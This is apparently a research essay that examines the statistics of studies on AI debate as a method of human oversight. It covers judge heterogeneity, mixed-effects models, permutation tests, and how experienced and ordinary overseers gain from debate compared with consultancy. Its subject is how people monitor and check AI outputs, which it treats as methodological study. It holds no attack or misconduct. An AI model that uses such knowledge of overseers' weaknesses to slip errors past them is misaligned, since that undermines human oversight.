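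A single analysis choice can largely determine a study's result. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed an earlier study in many reasonable ways, and only a few gave a result similar to the original. The result depended strongly on how the analysis modelled time. In a debate study, the equivalent choice might be whether to include the researchers who served as judges.

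When an inclusion rule changes the result, how analysts should respond depends on whether the rule is arbitrary. Nobody has a strong reason to require five judgments rather than six, so a gain that disappears at six is fragile. But including filtered judges gives a result for everyone the researchers recruited, while excluding them gives a result for the people they would actually employ, and an average of the two would describe neither group. Analysts should also check how much data each cell contains, since a cell with four judges can differ from the rest by chance.

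Agreement among the cells can mislead too, because they reuse most of the same judgments. Simonsohn and colleagues show this with a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The original researchers first ran the analysis with the two deadliest storms, then excluded them. Simonsohn and colleagues tried 1,728 combinations of reasonable choices, including six ways of dropping extreme storms. The effect had the predicted direction in 1,704 of them but was statistically significant in only 37.

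To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the names among the storms 500 times and repeated all 1,728 analyses each time. In 425 of the shuffles, at least 37 analyses were significant. The near-unanimous direction of the results was also unremarkable (p = 0.16), because analyses of the same data tend to agree whether or not the effect is real.

The equivalent for a debate study is to shuffle the labels "debate" and "consultancy" within each judge's own judgments and recalculate the whole grid several thousand times. Each judge keeps the same overall accuracy and the same number of sessions under each protocol, so any composition effect remains. In case A, the pooled gain would average 5.5 points in the shuffled data, the same gain as in the invented study, so the test would correctly show no evidence that debate caused it.

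This test assumes that any of a judge's sessions could equally well have been a debate or a consultancy. That is roughly true of Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the software assigned the formats, although a careful version of the test would preserve the Latin square. It isn't true of the NYU study, where debates began four months before consultancies. Shuffling only among sessions from the same month would help, but debates from before June would have no consultancies to be swapped with.

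## Does the gain hold for typical overseers?

An organisation that wants its staff to judge debates needs to know how the gain is spread among judges. Let $g_j$ be judge *j*'s accuracy in debate minus their accuracy in consultancy. The average gain is the mean of the $g_j$, and the median judge's gain is the middle value when the $g_j$ are sorted. The share who gain is the fraction of judges with $g_j$ above zero.

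Two of the invented studies from earlier show how much these measures can differ. In case B, only the two veterans gain from debate. In the other, the two veterans excel at consultancy but do worse in debate.

| | Case B | Veterans who excel at consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of each of 2 veterans | +15 points | −15 points |
| Gain of each of 6 others | 0 | +8.3 points |
| Average gain | 3.75 points | 2.5 points |
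| Median judge's gain | 0 | 8.3 points |
| Share who gain | 25% | 75% |

Case B has the higher average gain, but debate helps three times as many people in the other study. The average is the right measure of how many mistakes debate would prevent if everyone did the same amount of work. The median is a better guide to what debate would do for the next ordinary recruit. If debate helps well under 100% of judges, that is a reason not to impose one protocol on everyone. In the other study, letting the veterans keep consultancy while everyone else switches to debate would raise the average gain from 2.5 points to 6.25.

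Real judges can differ this much, at least when they are AI models. Carro and colleagues showed the same set of debates to several models and compared each model's accuracy before and after. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 3.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell by 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 6.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Across these five models, the average change was almost exactly zero and the median was −0.5. Three smaller open models got worse, one of them by 25 points. These changes don't measure gains over consultancy, and luck could explain most of the small ones.

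Each of those models judged nearly 200 debates. Human judges complete far fewer, so their individual gains are too noisy to tell how many are really above zero.

### What a mixed-effects model assumes

A mixed-effects model avoids this problem by estimating how much judges differ overall, without relying on each person's raw score. Each judge can be drawn as a line on a chart, from their accuracy in consultancy on the left to their accuracy in debate on the right. With only a random intercept, some lines can sit higher than others but all have the same slope, so every judge gains equally from debate. Adding a random slope lets the slopes differ too, so some judges can gain more than others and a few may lose accuracy. The model assumes that the heights and slopes follow bell curves, and it estimates how wide those curves are.

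Michael and colleagues included both kinds of variation in the model they used as a robustness check. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of being right. For their sessions with human experts, it comes down to two equations:

$$\text{Debate: } \text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = 1.8 + u_j$$

$$\text{Consultancy: } \text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = 1.8 - 0.7 + u_j + v_j$$

Here $u_j$ is judge *j*'s general skill, with a variance of 0.2, and $v_j$ is extra skill at consultancy, with a variance of 0.3. A judge with zero for both has odds of about 6 to 1 of being right in debate (86%) and 3 to 1 in consultancy (75%), so consultancy halves that judge's odds of a correct answer (p = 0.0487).

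Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a gain of $0.7 - v_j$, so a judge does better in debate whenever $v_j$ is below 0.7. The standard deviation of $v_j$ is the square root of 0.3, about 0.55, so 0.7 is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. About 90% of a bell curve lies below that point, so at face value about 90% of judges like these do better in debate.

The same figures imply an average gain of about 12 points, and a gain of about 11 for a judge in the middle of both curves. Among judges of average general skill, a tenth would gain at least 26 points and another tenth would gain nothing or do worse. If the extra variance were 1.0 instead of 0.3, the share who gain would fall to about 76%. The paper doesn't report these shares and gains, which are calculated from its published estimates.

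### Why 90% is a shaky figure

Nineteen people are too few to estimate a variance precisely, especially with so few sessions each. If everyone had judged eight human debates and five human consultancies, chance alone would give a judge's observed gain a variance of about 2.1 on the log-odds scale, seven times the model's estimate of 0.3 for real differences between judges. By a rough calculation, that estimate then has a standard error of about 0.8. The true variance could be zero, in which case everyone gains, or as high as 1.9, in which case about 69% do.

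The model's other estimates look just as unstable. Its estimate of the extra variance is 0.6 for GPT-4 debates and 2.8 for GPT-4 consultancies, although the two settings had similar numbers of sessions.

The average effect is also uncertain, since a p-value of 0.0487 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 1.4. Even if the variance were exactly 0.3, the share of judges who gain could be from about 50% to 99%.

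The paper's model also has a problem that more data of the same kind wouldn't fix. It treats $u_j$ and $v_j$ as unrelated, and the gain depends only on $v_j$, so the model assumes that people who are excellent at judging debates gain no more from debate than anyone else. But we want to find out whether the two judges with perfect records do gain more.

A bell curve can also overstate how many judges gain. In case B, the eight judges' gains have a mean of 3.75 points and a standard deviation of 6.9. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put 71% of judges above zero, but only two of the eight gain anything.

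A random effect for judges stops the analysis from treating one person's 20 sessions as if they came from 20 people, which usually widens the margin of error. But the outstanding judges remain in the data and still pull up the average. Only a leave-one-judge-out analysis, which recalculates the result with each judge removed in turn, shows by how much.

### Debate with ordinary participants

Several newer studies use larger and less specialised pools of judges. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online research, and kept 507 across five experiments. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, and removed others at random to balance the groups.

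Each person took part in one session about a scientific or technological claim. In the two experiments most relevant here, 92 people read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 80 questioned a single consultant. The debate judges' accuracy improved by 16.3 points (p = .028), while the consultancy judges' accuracy fell slightly.

That p-value compares the same people before and after a debate, so it doesn't show that debate beats consultancy. A test of two proportions on the final accuracies gives p ≈ 0.25 for the 8.9-point difference. Comparing how much each group improved gives a difference of 18.8 points and p ≈ 0.03. The second comparison overstates debate's advantage if its judges had low initial accuracy by chance, because they were then likely to improve somewhat anyway. Both p-values are calculated from the published counts and aren't corrected for multiple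 tests.

In this experiment, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges' mistakes, but it led far fewer judges to abandon a correct answer. About a fifth of the judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one under each protocol (19 of 92 in debate and 16 of 80 in consultancy). However, 18 consultancy judges abandoned a correct answer, compared with four debate judges.

Rahman and colleagues saw something similar among people with mainstream views on COVID-19. These judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges changed their answers in much the same way under both protocols.

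Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people on Prolific to find 34 judges with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, who then judged claims from a pool of 121. Debate's advantage was about ten points larger in the mainstream group. A mixed-effects model gave an odds ratio of 1.55 for this difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13), so the difference could be due to chance.

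Their model has a random intercept for each judge but no random slope, so the estimated gain can differ between the two belief groups but not between judges in the same group. The model therefore can't estimate the share of sceptics whom debate helps. That share could be well above half, even though the sceptics' average gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2).

Carro and colleagues also split their judges by initial belief. Debate raised accuracy by 24 points among judges who began with a false general belief about the technology and by 9 points among those who began with a true one. Judges with little initial confidence gained only about four points more than the rest. None of these subgroup results is statistically significant after correction.

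### A baseline that is right three times out of four

Debate looks less impressive when compared with an AI adviser that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) compared simple forms of help with "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it chooses. They selected questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban so that the AI would be right 75% of the time, and told participants that it was usually but not always right.

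In their first study, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. Readers of the arguments were right 73% of the time, against 69% for the others, which was not a significant overall improvement. Neither group beat the AI's own accuracy of 75%. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help on the questions the AI got wrong.

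The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also received a list of points to check. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it (p = 0.19). This form of assistance failed with well-paid people who had plenty of time, but the study didn't test debate.

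The study's participants were about equally accurate. The standard deviation of their accuracy was six points with the list and four without it. Luck alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about six points on 48 questions at 74% accuracy.

The judges may have differed in skill but scored alike because they deferred to the same AI. If they had all accepted its answer every time, each would have scored exactly 75%. A narrow range of scores therefore doesn't prove that a study has avoided dependence on a few exceptional judges.

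Recchia and colleagues also allowed substitutions, and at least one freelancer delegated the work to someone else. A leave-one-judge-out analysis depends on each judge label in the data referring to one person, which is hard to guarantee when people work from home.

### Why no study compares veterans with novices

None of these studies measures how much more, or less, an experienced judge gains from debate than a newcomer does.

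| Study | Judges | Judgments per judge | Obstacle to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | About 22 | All had months of practice or relevant training |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | About 45, after about 160 earlier ones | All passed a filter and practised for weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | About 13 | The groups differ in beliefs, not experience |
| Carro and colleagues | 172 in single-judge debate and consultancy | 1 | Nobody had practised |
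| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 | 4 | Nobody had practised for long |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 | 48 | There were no debates |

Comparing results across studies doesn't show whether the gain holds for typical overseers. The NYU judges had to rely on quotations from a hidden story, while the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study arrived with opinions about COVID-19. The experts ranged from human debaters to Claude Opus 4.5. If debate helped one pool of judges more than another, any of these differences could be the reason.

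### Many judges or many judgments

Researchers who can afford a fixed number of sessions have to choose between a few busy judges and many occasional ones. Suppose *J* judges each make *m* judgments under each protocol, with an accuracy of about *p*. The variance of their average gain is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{2p(1-p)}{Jm}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the judges' true gains. The first term comes from having sampled these judges and not others. The second comes from luck in individual sessions. More judgments from the same people reduce only the second term, while more people reduce both.

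The table shows the standard error of the average gain for 2,000 judgments under each protocol, assuming τ is ten percentage points and *p* is 80%.

| Judges | Judgments per judge and protocol | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 3.4 points |
| 40 | 50 | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |

With ten judges, a true gain of five points would be about 1.5 standard errors, which is too small to count as significant. With 200 judges, it would be about 3.5. The standard error with ten judges would never fall below 3.2 points, however many judgments they made. Increasing the number of judges from 200 to 2,000 would reduce the standard error very little.

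Training changes the calculation because each new judge costs money before producing any data. Suppose that recruiting and training one person costs as much as *c* pairs of sessions, where a pair is one debate and one consultancy. The most efficient number of judgments per protocol is then

$$m = \frac{\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,c}}{\tau}$$

With the same values as before, this gives about 18 if training costs as much as ten pairs, and 40 if it costs as much as 50. Long training is therefore a good reason to use fewer judges and give each one more debates. But someone who judges 200 debates becomes a veteran, so a study with ten such judges estimates the gain for veterans, even if it recruited ordinary people.

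Asking each person for a single judgment prevents anyone from dominating the result, but it also doesn't show how skilled each person is. If we ignore sampling error, Carro and colleagues' final accuracies imply that between 9% and 51% of people would be right after debate but wrong after consultancy. At the upper end, another 42% would be right only after consultancy. The final answers alone can't narrow this range because nobody experienced both protocols.

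The formula also gives the sample size needed for a proper comparison of veterans and novices. Researchers could recruit newcomers, train a random half of them, and then have everyone judge ten debates and ten consultancies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the two groups' gains, they would need about 66 people in each group. A five-point difference would require about 260 in each. These figures assume the same values of τ and *p*, and don't include the training sessions.

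### The same problem in radiology and psychology

Radiology researchers have long used this kind of design to test whether a new scanner or computer aid improves diagnosis. Several radiologists read scans of the same patients with and without the new technology. The standard analyses of these "reader studies" treat both the readers and the patients as samples from larger populations. A hospital wants to know how the technology would work for its own radiologists and patients, so the margin of error has to allow for different readers and scans.

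In reader studies, a radiologist can read the same scan twice, usually several weeks apart so that the memory fades. Hidden-text debates lack this advantage, but debate researchers can still follow reader studies by reporting results for each judge, and by giving all judges the same questions, as Khan and colleagues did.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described a closely related mistake that he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Psychologists of language often tested many people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about words in general. Their statistics allowed for differences between people but treated the words as if no others existed. A significant result could depend on a few unusual words and disappear with a new list.

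As with Clark's words, a debate study's result may hold for its particular judges but not for a new group if the analysis ignores the differences between judges. Ignoring differences between questions can cause the same problem. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, the log-odds that participants gave to the correct answer had a standard deviation about three times as large between questions as between participants.

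If debate's gain also varies from question to question with a standard deviation of ω, a study with *Q* questions has an extra variance of about ω²/*Q*, which adding judges doesn't reduce. With Khan and colleagues' 47 questions and an ω of ten points, this alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. In a study with thousands of judges and only a few dozen questions, most of the uncertainty would come from the questions.

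Treating judges as a sample does not establish which population they represent. No statistical model can make the NYU study's debaters and researchers a random sample of the people who will one day oversee AI systems.

### Two readings of the perfect pair

One of the two NYU judges with perfect records, a co-author of the paper, argues that more careful judging could raise debate accuracy to 90% or more. For this to support debate as a method of oversight, four things need to be true:

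1. The pair's record reflects real skill as well as luck.
2. Most of that skill is care.
3. Other people can learn to be as careful.
4. Care doesn't help just as much, or more, in consultancy.

Luck probably improved the record but is unlikely to explain all of it. Michael and colleagues' analysis of mistakes offers some evidence that care also mattered. In nine of the 24 misjudged debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. If attentive judges had got all nine right, accuracy would have been 139 out of 154, or 90.3%, almost exactly the co-author's figure. This calculation is optimistic because a mistake could have several causes, and because the researchers already knew the correct answers when they classified the mistakes, which can make an argument look clearer than it was at the time.

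Nobody has yet trained ordinary judges to be more careful and measured the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on programming tasks and resolved hidden defects in 28% of tasks in the first round and 51% in the second. This suggests people can improve quickly. But success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and finding a software defect is different from noticing an argument in a debate.

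The co-author expects careful judging to help less in consultancy, and the judge overlooked a clear argument in only five of the 25 misjudged consultancies. But there were fewer consultancies than debates, so correcting those five would still raise consultancy accuracy from 74.0% to 79.2%. On these figures, careful judging would make both protocols more accurate but would increase debate's advantage only from 10.5 points to 11.1.

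The opposing reading is that debate worked because of exceptional judges, so ordinary judges may not gain from it. The pair judged a large share of the debates, and the calculated gain without them could be as low as two points. Ordinary overseers would probably be less skilled than even the remaining 17 judges, who were mostly competitive debaters.

Less skilled judges may not gain less from debate. They will make more mistakes under both debate and consultancy, and debate might prevent more of them. Carro and colleagues' least confident judges appeared to gain slightly more than the others. Jiang and colleagues found that the weakest of their AI judges did better with a cooperative protocol than with debate, but that result doesn't measure debate's advantage over consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found a ten-point gain among people with no special training in judging debates, which is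 good evidence against the claim that only experts benefit, although it comes from a different task.

Both readings could be true. Careful specialists could reach 90% accuracy with debate even if most people do only slightly better with debate than with consultancy. Which result matters more depends on who the overseers will be.

### Trained specialists

Michael and colleagues propose recruiting specialists who are skilled at judging but not experts in the subject, training them to give accurate probabilities, and giving them continuous feedback. Their decisions would then be used to train an AI judge, which would do most of the training of AI debaters.

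An organisation could search for people like the perfect pair and employ only them, in which case the average person's performance would hardly matter. The relevant evidence would come from selected and practised judges, such as those in Khan and colleagues' study, who were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. The organisation should still compare its specialists' results in debate and consultancy, since very good judges may also be very good at questioning a consultant.

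Specialists would need a reliable way to learn. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback their judges received after each session may not be available once a debate system is in use. An organisation could train judges on questions with known answers, but their skill might not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

Relying on an AI judge could also give a few people more influence. If two specialists supplied a quarter of the judgments used to train it, their blind spots could affect every debate it decided. A leave-one-judge-out analysis would then mean retraining the AI judge without each specialist's judgments in turn and testing whether its accuracy changed.

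In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who rated their own Python skills highly were better overseers, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For technical work, hiring people who know the subject may be more useful than hiring people with long experience of working with AI.

### A large ordinary workforce

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study in which tutors reviewed students' conversations with an AI system, predicts that a wider range of people will oversee AI in less critical tasks. They would do this alongside their main job and might receive little training.

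For typical overseers, the median gain and the share of judges who gain matter more than the best judges' results. The studies with Prolific participants are the closest evidence, although people who sign up for online experiments and pass attention checks aren't a random sample of office workers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their actual work.

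Organisations with such a workforce should also check when the gain occurs. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a simpler kind of help, showing people an AI model's two most likely answers. On questions where the model had low confidence, this raised human accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right (p = 0.006), but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = 0.213). An average over all questions would look encouraging even if the help did little where people most need to catch mistakes.

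An ordinary workforce could pass difficult cases to specialists. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. About 56% of the remaining judgments must have been correct, so specialists would have to handle nearly three-quarters of the work.
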